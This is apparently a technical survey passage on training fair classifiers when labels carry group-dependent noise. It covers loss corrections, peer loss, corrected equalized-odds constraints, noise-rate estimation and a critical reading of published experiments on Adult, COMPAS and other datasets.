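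For the logistic loss the correction has a simple form. If $t$ is the model's score for a person, with positive scores favouring the positive class, the algebra reduces to

$$\tilde\ell_+=\ell_+-\frac{\epsilon^+}{1-\epsilon^+-\epsilon^-}\,t,\qquad \tilde\ell_-=\ell_-+\frac{\epsilon^-}{1-\epsilon^+-\epsilon^-}\,t$$

The corrected loss is the ordinary loss plus a linear term, which adds no curvature, so training a linear model remains a convex problem with no false minima. Natarajan and colleagues prove this for any convex loss whose second derivative is the same for both labels. The logistic, squared and Huber losses meet this condition, but the hinge loss used in support vector machines does not.

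The straight line also lets the corrected loss on an observed positive fall without limit as the score rises. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that the corrected loss can be negative even when the original loss never is. A linear model can't exploit this much, because similar people carry conflicting labels and lowering the loss on one raises it on another. A deep network can memorise each label separately and drive its training loss down indefinitely. *SIGUA* (2018) identifies this as a cause of overfitting and offers a version that keeps the loss from going negative.

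### What the correction costs

Both formulas divide by $\Delta=1-\epsilon^+-\epsilon^-$. When $\Delta$ is small, the two corrected losses differ widely, and a large sample is needed to average out the difference. The table uses the same prediction as before, with losses of 0.3 and 1.2.

| $\epsilon^+$, $\epsilon^-$ | $\Delta$ | Charge if observed positive | Charge if observed negative | Average for a clean positive | Standard deviation |
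|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 1.33 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 0.55, 0.35 | 0.10 | −4.65 | 4.35 | 0.30 | 4.48 |

The second row multiplies every term in the numerators by ten. The average is still exactly right, but estimating it as precisely as in the first row takes about 76 times as many people. Natarajan and colleagues' guarantee similarly weakens as $\Delta$ shrinks, because their bound on the excess loss contains a term proportional to $1/\Delta$.

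They also propose a second method that never produces a negative loss. It keeps the ordinary loss but weights observed positives by $(1+\epsilon^+-\epsilon^-)/2$ and observed negatives by $(1-\epsilon^++\epsilon^-)/2$ (0.55 and 0.45 in the first example). The weighted error on observed labels is then $\Delta/2$ times the clean error, plus a constant. The factor $\Delta/2$ doesn't matter with one population, but with group-dependent noise it differs between groups, so the trainer has to divide it out, which reintroduces the inflation.

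An unbiased correction doesn't always give the best accuracy. *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) simulated 1,000 examples with noise rates of 0.4 and 0.3 and tried a range of label weights. The unbiased weights did not give the best test accuracy, even though they used the true noise rates. The advantage of the best weights over the unbiased ones disappeared when the data had few features relative to the number of examples.

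### Backward and forward correction

The same idea extends to any number of classes through the transition matrix $T$. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, describe two procedures. Backward correction multiplies the vector of losses by the inverse matrix $T^{-1}$. With two classes this is the surrogate loss again:

$$T^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\1.2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\1.2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.04\\1.33\end{pmatrix}$$

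Forward correction changes the prediction and keeps the loss the same. Suppose 20% of clean positives and 10% of clean negatives are mislabeled. If the network gives a person a 90% chance of being a clean positive, the chance of an observed positive is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.1=0.73$, and training compares 0.73 with the observed label. Because this adjustment accounts for the noise, the network learns to predict clean labels. The trainer removes the adjustment when the network is in use.

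Forward correction never inverts a matrix and never gives a negative loss. It also limits the effect of a single wrong label. When a network is certain that an example is positive but the recorded label is negative, the corrected cross-entropy loss is at most $-\ln 0.2=1.61$, whereas the ordinary loss has no upper limit. However, forward correction has a weaker guarantee than backward correction, which gives the right expected loss for every model. It guarantees only that the best model on noisy data is also the best on clean data, and this requires a suitable loss, such as cross-entropy, and a network flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. In Patrini and colleagues' experiments on images and film reviews, forward correction did better than backward, which they attribute to avoiding the matrix inversion. Where backward correction is unstable, they suggest first mixing $T$ with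 the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming less noise than there is. De Mello Canalli's Fair Transition Loss, the subject of a later section, builds on forward correction.

### Peer loss

Both procedures need every entry of $T$. Liu and Guo (2019), in *Peer Loss Functions*, wanted a loss that works without them. For each training example $i$, their method draws two other examples at random and pairs the features of one with the label of the other:

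$$\ell_{\text{peer}}(f(x_i),\tilde y_i)=\ell(f(x_i),\tilde y_i)-\ell(f(x_{i_1}),\tilde y_{i_2})$$

The second term measures how well the model would match the labels by chance, since $x_{i_1}$ and $\tilde y_{i_2}$ are independent. With the 0-1 loss, a model that labels everyone positive has an average peer loss of zero, however common positives are. Only agreement above chance brings the average below zero. Liu and Guo prove that the expected peer loss on noisy labels is $\Delta$ times its value on clean labels. Multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change which model is best, so the trainer needs to know only that the two noise rates sum to less than 1.

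The catch is what the loss minimises. With the 0-1 loss it is the sum of the false positive and false negative rates, the quantity whose ranking survives noise in Menon and colleagues' result. When the two classes are equally common, that ranking matches accuracy. Otherwise it doesn't, and Liu and Guo multiply the second term by a weight $\alpha$:

$$\alpha=1-\Delta\cdot\frac{P(y=+1)-P(y=-1)}{P(\tilde y=+1)-P(\tilde y=-1)}$$

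If a fifth of people have a positive clean label and the noise rates are 0.2 and 0.1, then $\alpha=0.19$. Computing $\alpha$ requires the noise rates and the base rate, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary, so in practice the trainer tunes $\alpha$ on held-out data.

Liu and Guo compared peer loss with the surrogate loss on ten standard datasets, using a small neural network and giving the surrogate loss the true noise rates. On German credit, with 10% of negatives and 30% of positives flipped, peer loss reached 72.7% accuracy and the surrogate loss 64.5%. The surrogate loss did worse than always guessing the larger class, which contains 70% of the people in that dataset. But on an image dataset with noise rates of 20% and 40%, the surrogate loss reached 75.5% and peer loss 67.2%.

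Wang and colleagues adapt peer loss to group-dependent noise. They draw the two extra examples from the same group as example $i$ and divide the result by that group's $\Delta_z$, which makes an error count equally in every group:

$$\ell_{\text{gp}}(f(x_i),\tilde y_i)=\frac{1}{\Delta_{z_i}}\Big(\ell(f(x_i),\tilde y_i)-\alpha\,\ell(f(x_{i_1}),\tilde y_{i_2})\Big)$$

They prove that with balanced classes in every group, the expected value on noisy labels equals the clean 0-1 risk minus one half. Real groups are rarely balanced, so each group needs its own $\alpha$. In Wang and colleagues' main Adult experiment, the injected noise and the base rates implied by their case study give an $\alpha$ of about 0.49 for women and 1.23 for men. They tuned a single shared value instead, and 0.3 worked best.

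| Method | What the trainer must know for each group | Can the loss be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate loss / backward correction | both noise rates | yes |
| Forward correction | both noise rates | no |
| Peer loss (one population) | only that the rates sum to less than 1, if classes are balanced; otherwise a tuned $\alpha$ | yes |
| Group-weighted peer loss | $\Delta_z$, plus $\alpha$ if classes are unbalanced | yes |

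### Correcting the constraint

A corrected loss does nothing for a constraint that still counts observed labels. The previous section inverted the relation between observed and clean rates, and a rearrangement makes the inversion easier to use. In group $z$, let $r_z$ be the share of people the model flags, $q_z$ the share who are both flagged and recorded as positive, and $\tilde\pi_z$ the share recorded as positive. Then

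$$\text{TPR}_z=\frac{q_z-\epsilon_z^-\,r_z}{\tilde\pi_z-\epsilon_z^-},\qquad \text{FPR}_z=\frac{(r_z-q_z)-\epsilon_z^+\,r_z}{(1-\tilde\pi_z)-\epsilon_z^+}$$

If everyone in the group were a clean negative, a share $\epsilon_z^-$ of the flagged people would still be recorded as positive. The numerator of the TPR formula subtracts these expected false records, and the denominator subtracts those expected in the whole group, which leaves only the clean positives' contribution. In the balanced group with 30% noise from the previous section, the model flagged half the people, and 31% of the group were both flagged and recorded as positive. The formula gives $(0.31-0.15)/(0.50-0.30)=0.80$, the clean TPR.

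The TPR formula contains only $\epsilon^-$, the rate at which clean negatives become observed positives, and the FPR formula contains only $\epsilon^+$. An equal opportunity constraint therefore requires only one noise rate per group, although the corrected loss still requires both.

The denominators equal $\Delta_z$ times the group's share of clean positives or clean negatives, so they can be tiny. For example, in a group of 500 people with 30% clean negatives and noise rates of 0.55 and 0.35, the denominator of the FPR is 0.03. If the model flags 70% of the group, the estimated FPR has a standard error of about 0.6, which is far too large to check a tolerance of 0.02.

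### The constraints that Wang, Liu and Levy print

Wang and colleagues' surrogate constraints don't use this inversion. Their expression for the TPR is $(1-\epsilon_z^+)\,\widetilde{\text{TPR}}_z+\epsilon_z^+\,\widetilde{\text{FPR}}_z$, which is the faulty Lemma 1 from the previous section computed on a sample. When applied to Model 1 from that section, which is fair on the clean labels, this expression widens the apparent TPR gap from 18 points to 25.

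Some algebra gives the size of the error in general. The clean TPR is exactly $r_z+(1-\pi_z)(\text{TPR}_z-\text{FPR}_z)$, where $\pi_z$ is the base rate. The printed formula works out to

$$r_z+(1-\pi_z)\,s_z\,(\text{TPR}_z-\text{FPR}_z),\qquad s_z=\Delta_z(1-a_z-b_z)$$

With no noise, $s_z=1$ and the formula is correct. As noise grows, $s_z$ shrinks towards zero and the formula approaches $r_z$, the group's rate of positive predictions, so equalising it across groups amounts to demographic parity. For the Adult rates and base rates used above, $s_z$ is about 0.10 for women and 0.01 for men, so a constraint meant to enforce equalized odds would nearly enforce demographic parity. The paper's printed constraints for peer loss have the same fault. In a balanced group with symmetric noise, they multiply the observed gap between TPR and FPR by $\Delta_z$ instead of dividing by it.

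Wang, Liu and Levy released the code behind the published results as *fair classification with noisy labels*. It keeps the constraints in a separate file, so the constraint that ran may differ from the printed one. Either way, the reported violations are real measurements, because the test labels were clean, but they aren't evidence that the correct inversion works. If the code follows the paper, some of the gains in fairness may come from pushing the model's TPR and FPR together. When base rates differ, a model can have both equal positive rates and equalized odds only if its TPR and FPR are nearly the same, and such a model is fair but close to useless as a classifier.

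### The full problem and how training runs

With the correct inversion, written $\widehat{\text{TPR}}_z$ and $\widehat{\text{FPR}}_z$ for its sample versions, the joint problem under equalized odds is

$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\tilde\ell_{z_i}\big(f(x_i),\tilde y_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\big|\widehat{\text{TPR}}_z-\widehat{\text{TPR}}_{z'}\big|\le\delta,\ \ \big|\widehat{\text{FPR}}_z-\widehat{\text{FPR}}_{z'}\big|\le\delta$$

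for every pair of groups. Training then goes as follows.

1. Collect the two noise rates for each group and check them against the records. The share recorded as positive must exceed $\epsilon_z^-$, and the share recorded as negative must exceed $\epsilon_z^+$. If either check fails, the rates can't be right, or the group is too small to tell.
2. Replace each person's loss with the surrogate loss for that person's group and observed label.
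3. Give each person a fixed weight in the constraint. In the balanced group with 30% noise, a flagged person counts $0.7/0.2=+3.5$ towards the group's TPR if recorded as positive and $-0.3/0.2=-1.5$ if recorded as negative. Averaging these over the whole group gives the corrected TPR.
4. Fit the model to the surrogate loss plus a penalty for each violated constraint, raise the penalties on constraints that are still violated, and fit again until every gap is within $\delta$.
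5. Choose between candidate models by their surrogate loss and corrected gaps on held-out records.

The weights in step 3 depend on the data and the noise rates but not on the model, so the corrected constraint is no harder to optimise than an ordinary one. Any solver for fairness constraints can handle it. Wang and colleagues used a method that turns the problem into a series of weighted classification tasks.

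### Experiments with known rates

Wang and colleagues split each dataset 80/20, flipped labels in the training part only, and fitted logistic regression under equalized odds. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Dataset | Records | $\delta$ | Groups and injected rates ($\epsilon^+$ / $\epsilon^-$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32,561 | 2% | women 0.15 / 0.45; men 0.55 / 0.35 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 2% | women 0.15 / 0.45; men 0.55 / 0.35 |
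| Law school | 18,692 | 2% | white 0.15 / 0.45; Black 0.55 / 0.35 |
| COMPAS arrests, 2 groups | 6,644 | 5% | white 0.30 / 0.40; Black 0.25 / 0.15 |
| COMPAS arrests, 4 groups | 6,644 | 5% | white men 0.10 / 0.45; Black men 0.35 / 0.10; white women 0.45 / 0.35; Black women 0.25 / 0.55 |
| COMPAS violent crime, 4 groups | 5,278 | 5% | the same four pairs |

These noise rates are severe. For men in Adult and German credit, $\Delta$ is 0.10, as in the second row of the earlier table. The results below use the true noise rates. Each cell gives the fairness violation, then accuracy, both on clean test labels.

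| Dataset | Trained on clean labels | Noisy labels, no correction | Surrogate loss | Group-weighted peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.47 / 83.76 | 8.36 / 76.08 | 1.46 / 81.16 | 1.18 / 77.00 |
| COMPAS arrests, 2 groups | 2.27 / 65.16 | 2.98 / 60.72 | 0.54 / 61.70 | 1.78 / 63.81 |
| COMPAS arrests, 4 groups | 5.89 / 66.00 | 12.93 / 53.70 | 0.88 / 65.70 | 1.36 / 60.27 |
| COMPAS violent, 4 groups | 0.37 / 60.18 | 7.16 / 52.20 | 4.81 / 53.14 | 2.06 / 55.64 |
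| German credit | 0.68 / 74.50 | 2.68 / 70.50 | 11.79 / 68.50 | 0.00 / 70.00 |
| Law school | 0.60 / 90.67 | 2.74 / 90.16 | 0.36 / 90.26 | 0.03 / 90.32 |

The surrogate loss did best on Adult and on arrests with four groups. On Adult, it cut the violation from 8.36% to 1.46% and recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. On arrests, it recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. The accuracy figures are noisy, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points between runs on Adult.

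On German credit, the model trained with the surrogate loss had a violation of 11.79%, more than four times the 2.68% of the model with no correction, and it was less accurate. Wang and colleagues suspect that the small dataset caused high variance. This fits the arithmetic above, because the training set has 800 people and, for the men, each loss is a difference between terms several times larger than the loss itself.

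Group-weighted peer loss had a violation of 0.00% in every run, but almost certainly because it predicted the same class for nearly everybody. A model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap between groups, and on this dataset it is right 70% of the time, which matches peer loss's accuracy of 70.00%. The Law result looks similar, since every method there scored between 90.2% and 90.7%. On Adult, always predicting the lower income bracket would be right for about 76% of people, and peer loss reached 77%. The low violations therefore make peer loss look better than it is, and the surrogate loss results on Adult and on the four-group arrest data are better evidence that correction can restore both fairness and accuracy.

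Wang and colleagues also tried both corrections in the Adult experiment from the previous section that varied the noise in the women's labels. At 10% noise, the surrogate loss gave a violation of 5.15%, compared with 3.91% without correction. At 20% the two violations were about equal, and the surrogate loss gave a lower one only at 30% (3.63% against 7.23%) and 40% (1.13% against 5.14%). With group-weighted peer loss, the violation stayed between 1.2% and 3.1% throughout. A sound correction should not do worse than no correction at 10% noise, where $\Delta$ is still 0.8 and there are over 26,000 training records. The flaw in the printed constraint is one possible explanation.

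### Deep networks

All this evidence on fairness comes from logistic regression, which can't memorise its training labels. A network that memorises them breaks both the surrogate loss and the corrected constraint. It flags exactly the people recorded as positive, so in the balanced group with 30% noise the formula would put its TPR at $(0.50-0.15)/(0.50-0.30)=1.75$, which is impossible. The obvious remedy is to compute the constraint on held-out records, whose labels don't need to be any cleaner.

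No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to combine a corrected loss with a correctly inverted constraint in a deep network, though recent papers each supply a part. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (Novello and Tonello, 2025) corrects a family of deep-learning objectives for known noise rates, without any fairness constraint. It also describes a simpler method, which trains on the noisy labels and subtracts the noise rates from the network's output probabilities afterwards. With two classes, this moves the decision threshold from 0.5 to $(1-\epsilon^++\epsilon^-)/2$. Under group-dependent noise, the threshold would differ by group, so the model would need to know each person's group when it makes a decision.

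*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) trains deep networks for fairness when the errors are in the recorded group rather than the class label. *GFLC* (2025) handles group-dependent errors in the class labels by correcting the labels instead of the loss.

The closest match in design is an older paper, *Fair Classification with Instance-dependent Label Noise* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2022), which rewrites both the classification risk and the fairness measure in terms of noisy data, for errors that depend on a person's features. Wu and colleagues report that the method works on real datasets with synthetic noise. Assuming the noise rates are known is much more demanding in this setting, because the correction needs a transition matrix $T(x)$ for every value of the features, whereas group-dependent noise needs one per group (*Understanding Instance-Level Label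 Noise*, 2021).

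## When the noise rates are unknown: estimating them or planning for the worst case

The Edinburgh hospital's routine test recorded a heart attack in 55 of 504 women (10.9%) and 117 of 622 men (18.8%). From these records alone, the gap could mean that fewer of the women had heart attacks or that the test missed more of theirs. The cardiologists' review found heart attacks in 22.0% of the women and 21.1% of the men, which showed that the test had missed more of the women's. Most datasets come without such a review, so the trainer has to estimate the noise rates or choose a model that performs acceptably under any plausible rates.

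### What the records can and cannot reveal

A person's features narrow the possibilities but don't remove the ambiguity. For someone in group $z$ with features $x$, let $p_z(x)$ be the chance that the clean label is positive and $\tilde p_z(x)$ the chance that the observed label is. Under group-dependent noise,

$$\tilde p_z(x)=\epsilon_z^-+(1-\epsilon_z^+-\epsilon_z^-)\,p_z(x)$$

Suppose that $\tilde p_z(x)$ ranges from 0.10 to 0.80 across a group. Every label may be correct, with each person's chance of a heart attack, given their features, between 10% and 80%. Or the noise rates may be $\epsilon^+=0.20$ and $\epsilon^-=0.10$, with some people certain to be positive and others certain to be negative. Many rates in between also fit. All these explanations give each person the same chance of an observed positive, so more data can't distinguish them. But the records do limit $\epsilon^+$ to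 at most 0.20 and $\epsilon^-$ to at most 0.10.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, say that true labels are difficult to learn from biased ones without further assumptions. They assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness measure, and they reweight the training examples until the classifier satisfies it too.

Assuming equal base rates is one version of this. If the Edinburgh men's records were all correct and women had heart attacks as often as men, the test would have missed 42% of the women's heart attacks, since 10.9 is 58% of 18.8. The cardiologists' figure was 50%, so the assumption works fairly well here. When the groups' true base rates differ, the assumption wrongly counts the difference as label errors.

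*On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) lists the usual ways of estimating a transition matrix. One uses anchor points, people whose clean class is certain from their features. Among people who are certain to be positive, the share recorded as negative is $\epsilon^+$. If the group has no anchor points, taking the extremes of $\tilde p_z(x)$ gives the highest noise rates consistent with the records, so this approach tends to overestimate the noise. Other methods compare the predictions of a model trained on the noisy labels with those labels.

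Estimating the noise rates from a small sample with trusted labels requires the weakest assumptions, only that the sample is random and the rechecking reliable. Suppose a larger hospital with the Edinburgh rates rechecked 200 of the women its routine test had cleared. It would find about 25 missed heart attacks, which would put $\epsilon^+$ for women between roughly 0.39 and 0.58. This estimate is imprecise, but it shows that the women's records are inaccurate.

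### Confident learning within each group

Wang and colleagues had no trusted sample to work from, so they used confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced in 2019. It looks for people whose observed label a model confidently contradicts. Wang and colleagues apply it separately to each group:

1. Train a classifier on the observed labels and use it to predict each person's chance of being in each class.
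2. Set a confidence threshold for each class, equal to the average predicted chance of that class among the people recorded in it.
3. Count the people in each recorded class whose predicted chance of being positive, or of being negative, reaches the threshold for that class.
4. Scale these counts up so that they cover everyone in the recorded class, including the people who reached neither threshold.
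5. Read the noise rates and the base rate off the resulting table.

As an invented example, take a group with 400 recorded positives and 600 recorded negatives.

| | Confidently positive | Confidently negative | Scaled to the whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded positive (400) | 225 | 25 | 360 positive, 40 negative |
| Recorded negative (600) | 80 | 320 | 120 positive, 480 negative |

The method estimates that the group has 480 clean positives, of whom 120 have negative records, so $\epsilon^+=120/480=0.25$. Of the 520 estimated clean negatives, 40 have positive records, so $\epsilon^-=0.08$.

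Confident learning can mistake correct labels for errors when the model gives those labels a low probability. Suppose every label in a group is correct. Half the people have features that give them a 90% chance of being positive, the other half have a 10% chance, and the model predicts these chances exactly. Confident learning's thresholds for the two classes are then both 0.82. A tenth of the recorded positives come from the half with a 10% chance. The model gives them a 90% chance of being negative, which is above the threshold, so their labels are counted as errors. The same happens to a tenth of the recorded negatives. Confident learning therefore estimates both noise rates at 0.10 when they are zero, and a larger sample wouldn't help.

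Estimating noise rates this way can also produce a false difference between groups. If the features are less informative about a second group, giving chances of 70% and 30%, the same arithmetic puts both of that group's noise rates at 0.30. The correction would then treat the second group's labels as three times as unreliable, although every label in both groups is right. Small groups are especially prone to this error because a model usually learns less about them.

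### What a wrong estimate costs

Wang and colleagues bound the extra loss from training with estimated noise rates. For an observed positive, the surrogate loss multiplies the ordinary losses by $(1-\epsilon^-)/\Delta$ and $\epsilon^+/\Delta$, where $\Delta=1-\epsilon^+-\epsilon^-$. Let $\tau$ be the largest error in the estimated rates or in these two ratios. With enough data, the model trained on estimated rates has an average corrected loss at most $4\tau\bar\ell$ above the best achievable, where $\bar\ell$ is the largest possible loss on one example.

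The strength of this guarantee depends heavily on $\Delta$. If the true rates are 0.20 and 0.10 and the estimates are 0.18 and 0.09, $\tau$ is about 0.04 and the bound is $0.16\,\bar\ell$. The men in the main Adult experiment had rates of 0.55 and 0.35. Estimates of 0.53 and 0.34 would be just as close, but they would make $\Delta$ 0.13 instead of 0.10. Then $\tau$ would be 1.4 and the bound would be 5.7 times the largest possible loss, which guarantees nothing.

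Wang and colleagues also use the law of large numbers to argue that $\tau$ can be made arbitrarily small. This holds only if the estimates converge on the true rates, and in the example with correct labels they converge on 0.10.

They add that the extra fairness violation grows in proportion to $\tau$. This holds for their printed constraint, which is linear in the noise rates, but the correct inversion has a noise rate in its denominator. In the balanced group with 30% noise from earlier sections, where the clean TPR is 0.80, estimating $\epsilon^-$ as 0.25 gives a TPR of 0.74, and estimating it as 0.35 gives 0.90.

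These experiments used the same datasets and injected noise as those with known noise rates. Each cell gives the fairness violation, then accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset | No correction | Surrogate loss, estimated rates | Group-weighted peer loss, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 8.36 / 76.08 | 1.39 / 75.99 | 1.69 / 75.13 |
| COMPAS arrests, 2 groups | 2.98 / 60.72 | 0.36 / 62.30 | 1.05 / 65.31 |
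| COMPAS arrests, 4 groups | 12.93 / 53.70 | 2.48 / 58.80 | 1.40 / 57.56 |
| COMPAS violent, 4 groups | 7.16 / 52.20 | 7.76 / 55.40 | 0.68 / 52.70 |
| German credit | 2.68 / 70.50 | 11.08 / 71.50 | 1.64 / 70.50 |
| Law school | 2.74 / 90.16 | 1.98 / 89.92 | 0.57 / 90.29 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their methods work about as well with estimated noise rates as with true ones, but their results roughly support this only for fairness, where most violations stay well below the uncorrected ones. Using estimated rather than true rates lowered the surrogate loss's accuracy by 5 points on Adult and 7 on the four-group arrest data. Its accuracy on Adult was no better than training without a correction or predicting the lower income bracket for everyone, and it varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.45 points.

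The most informative test is the one in which they added no noise at all and ran the whole procedure, estimation included, on the original labels:

| | Adult | COMPAS arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Fair training, no correction | 0.47 / 83.76 | 4.46 / 65.46 |
| Surrogate loss | 3.51 / 76.97 | 2.90 / 63.07 |
| Group-weighted peer loss | 3.76 / 81.20 | 1.85 / 64.98 |

On Adult, correcting labels that had no injected errors lowered the surrogate loss's accuracy by 6.8 points, to about the same level as in the experiment with severe noise, and made the violation seven times as large. Confident learning may have treated ordinary unpredictability as label errors, since many people's incomes are hard to predict from census data.

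The corrections lowered the violation on the arrest data, which Wang and colleagues suggest may be because that data contains more human bias than Adult. But they measured the violation against the arrest records, so the drop is not evidence of hidden errors. If the records contained group-dependent errors, a model that was fair on the clean labels would normally show a violation when measured against the records. The printed constraint, which pushes each group's TPR and FPR together, could also have caused the drop.

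They warn that correcting accurate labels may increase inequality. A trainer who only suspects label noise should therefore recheck some labels before correcting any. Some methods in the next section search for the noise rates that work best on validation data instead of estimating them.

### Auditing for bias without clean labels

Confident learning is easier to defend as a way to choose which records to recheck. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) uses it to look for biased annotations in images. In segmentation, a label marks each pixel as inside or outside an object, such as a skin lesion. An annotator who draws loose outlines for dark-skinned patients and tight ones for light-skinned patients creates group-dependent label noise at the lesion edges.

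The audit trains several models, each on part of the data, so that each model is applied only to images it wasn't trained on. It then counts the pixels where a confident prediction contradicts the annotation and divides by the area that either the prediction or the annotation marks as object. Averaging this ratio over the images in each group gives an error rate for the group. A second figure shows the direction of the error, which standard overlap scores can't. It subtracts missing object pixels from surplus ones, so it is positive when annotators drew too much and negative when they drew too little.

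To test the audit, Parikh and colleagues shrank the outlines on a chosen share of the women's faces in a set of 30,000 photographs and left the men's unchanged. They also used 2,394 skin images with two to five annotations each, where they could assign loosely drawn outlines to darker skin. In both sets, they knew what the audit should find. They treat a further set of skin images, with only one annotation each, as exploratory because label error isn't the only possible cause of a disparity there.

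Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that, without verified outlines, their figures may reflect the model's own systematic errors. Their correction method has a similar weakness, because the user has to say which group has the better annotations. The method then trains the model to draw every outline in the style of that reference group. An automatic version picks the group with the lowest loss early in training, but a group can have low loss because its images are easier.

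### Errors that depend on the person

With instance-dependent noise, every value of $x$ has its own pair of noise rates. If the observed chance of a positive label is 0.3, the clean chance could be 0.3 with no errors, or 0.6 with half the positives recorded as negatives, and data from people with other features doesn't help determine which is right. The smallest and largest values of $\tilde p_z(x)$ also no longer give upper bounds on the group's noise rates.

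If somebody supplies the rates, the rest is arithmetic. The clean chance is

$$p_z(x)=\frac{\tilde p_z(x)-\epsilon_z^-(x)}{1-\epsilon_z^+(x)-\epsilon_z^-(x)}$$

and a group's TPR is the average of $p_z(x)$ over the people the model flags, multiplied by the share of the group it flags and divided by the group's base rate. But the denominator can be zero. The Edinburgh routine test cleared every patient whose troponin was below 50, so for a woman with a reading of 30 the record was negative whether or not she had had a heart attack. For a classifier that uses troponin, no correction can recover such cases from the records, even with the exact noise rates.

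Wu and colleagues' 2022 framework therefore uses extra structure. According to *GFLC*, the causal version of the framework uses the causal relations within the data to model the label noise and enforce counterfactual fairness at the same time. A classifier is counterfactually fair if its prediction for a person would have been the same had that person belonged to the other group, with everything that group membership causes changed to match. This requirement differs from equal TPRs, so we can infer little about equalized odds from their results. The user also has to supply the causal relations as an assumption.

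Tjandra and Wiens (2023) make no assumption about how the label errors arise. They start with a small set of people whose observed and correct labels are both known, and also train on the rest of the data. Zhang and colleagues note that methods for instance-dependent noise generally lack theoretical guarantees, although several do well in experiments.

### Writing down the biasing process

Someone who knows how the errors arose can describe the process explicitly. *ProbLog4Fairness* (November 2025) has the user write the biasing process as a short program in ProbLog, a language in which logical rules hold with given probabilities. In one example, a loan applicant from a poor neighbourhood who could repay has a 21% chance of being rejected because of bias, and some decisions are also random mistakes.

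If 5% of decisions are random mistakes (an invented figure), an applicant from a poor neighbourhood who could repay is recorded as approved with probability $0.79\times0.95+0.21\times0.05=0.76$. For one who could not repay, the probability is 0.05. The program therefore gives this group a transition matrix with $\epsilon^+=0.24$ and $\epsilon^-=0.05$. For applicants from other neighbourhoods, both rates are 0.05. Training applies these rules to a neural network's prediction and compares the result with the observed label. For label bias, this amounts to forward correction with a separate matrix for each group.

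A loan officer or a lawyer can read the rules and dispute them, an advantage over estimating a matrix directly. The language can also describe errors in the features. For example, days worked in the past three years is a poor proxy for job stability because it counts against women who took maternity leave. The user never has to choose a fairness measure, since the aim is to undo the bias that the program describes.

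*ProbLog4Fairness* takes the noise rates from domain knowledge or from a small subset with both biased and unbiased labels. It rules out learning them together with the classifier, because several combinations of rates and classifier would then fit the records equally well. The same difficulty arises in positive-unlabelled learning, where the recorded positives are reliable and everyone else could be either class. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* classifies unrecorded re-offending as a positive-unlabelled problem.

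On synthetic data, where the bias was known, the classifiers came close to the best achievable result in both accuracy and the gap in positive predictions between groups. With estimated rates, the method also reduced bias on real tabular and image data, and did better than methods designed for one fixed type of bias or fairness measure. But the standard set-up assumes that clean labels and features do not depend on the group, which implies equal base rates unless the user specifies otherwise. If the user overlooks this default, the method will treat real differences between groups as bias and remove them.

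### Choosing a model for the worst case

*Fair Learning with Biased Labels* (2026), which Heng-Chien Liou presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, does not assume a single set of noise rates. It assumes that people come from an ideal, unbiased distribution and that group-dependent noise then corrupts their labels. Because the noise process is uncertain, many clean distributions could have produced the same records. The method looks for the model with the lowest worst-case risk over these distributions, which is a minimax problem.

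The paper shows that this problem reduces to minimising a single corrected risk, which equals the observed risk minus a closed-form correction. Training therefore needs only the biased dataset.

A simple case shows why a correction should be subtracted. (The derivation is an illustration; the paper's correction covers a more general problem.) Suppose the only errors are clean positives recorded as negative, at random, and that these hidden positives make up a share $m$ of a group. When the model flags one of them, the records count a mistake where there is none. When it fails to flag one, the records miss a real mistake. The clean error rate $R$ and the observed rate $\tilde R$ are therefore related by

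$$R=\tilde R-m\,(2\,\text{TPR}-1)$$

For the Edinburgh women, $m=56/504=0.11$. A model that flags 80% of heart attacks and 10% of other cases disagrees with 18.9% of their routine records but is wrong about only 12.2% of the women. The correction, $0.11\times0.6$ or 6.7 points, is larger for models that find more of the missed heart attacks. Training on observed accuracy alone does not reward a model for finding them.

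When $m$ is unknown, the TPR can still be measured, because this kind of error doesn't distort it. If the TPR is above one half, $R$ falls as $m$ rises, so the worst case is the smallest $m$ the designer considers possible. If that is $m=0$, the correction disappears and training goes back to the observed labels. If the designer is confident that at least 5% of the group are hidden positives, the worst-case risk is $\tilde R-0.05(2\,\text{TPR}-1)$. A worst-case method therefore still needs outside knowledge of the noise, as a range instead of a single estimate, and its benefit depends on the lower end of that range.

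On semi-synthetic data, the paper's methods were more accurate and fairer than unconstrained training on biased labels, when both were evaluated on the unbiased labels. This is a weak baseline. A comparison with a loss correction that uses estimated noise rates, over a range of estimation errors, would be more useful. The paper also uses its results to question whether fairness reduces accuracy, a debate covered in a later section.

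### When the group record is wrong

A person's recorded group can be wrong too, for instance because survey respondents conceal it. This problem turns out to be easier. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, assume that a share $\alpha$ of the people recorded in group 1 really belong to group 0, and a share $\beta$ of those recorded in group 0 really belong to group 1. They also assume that these misplaced people are typical of their true groups. If the model's positive prediction rates are $r_1$ and $r_0$, the recorded groups show

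$$\tilde r_1=(1-\alpha)r_1+\alpha r_0,\qquad \tilde r_0=\beta r_1+(1-\beta)r_0$$

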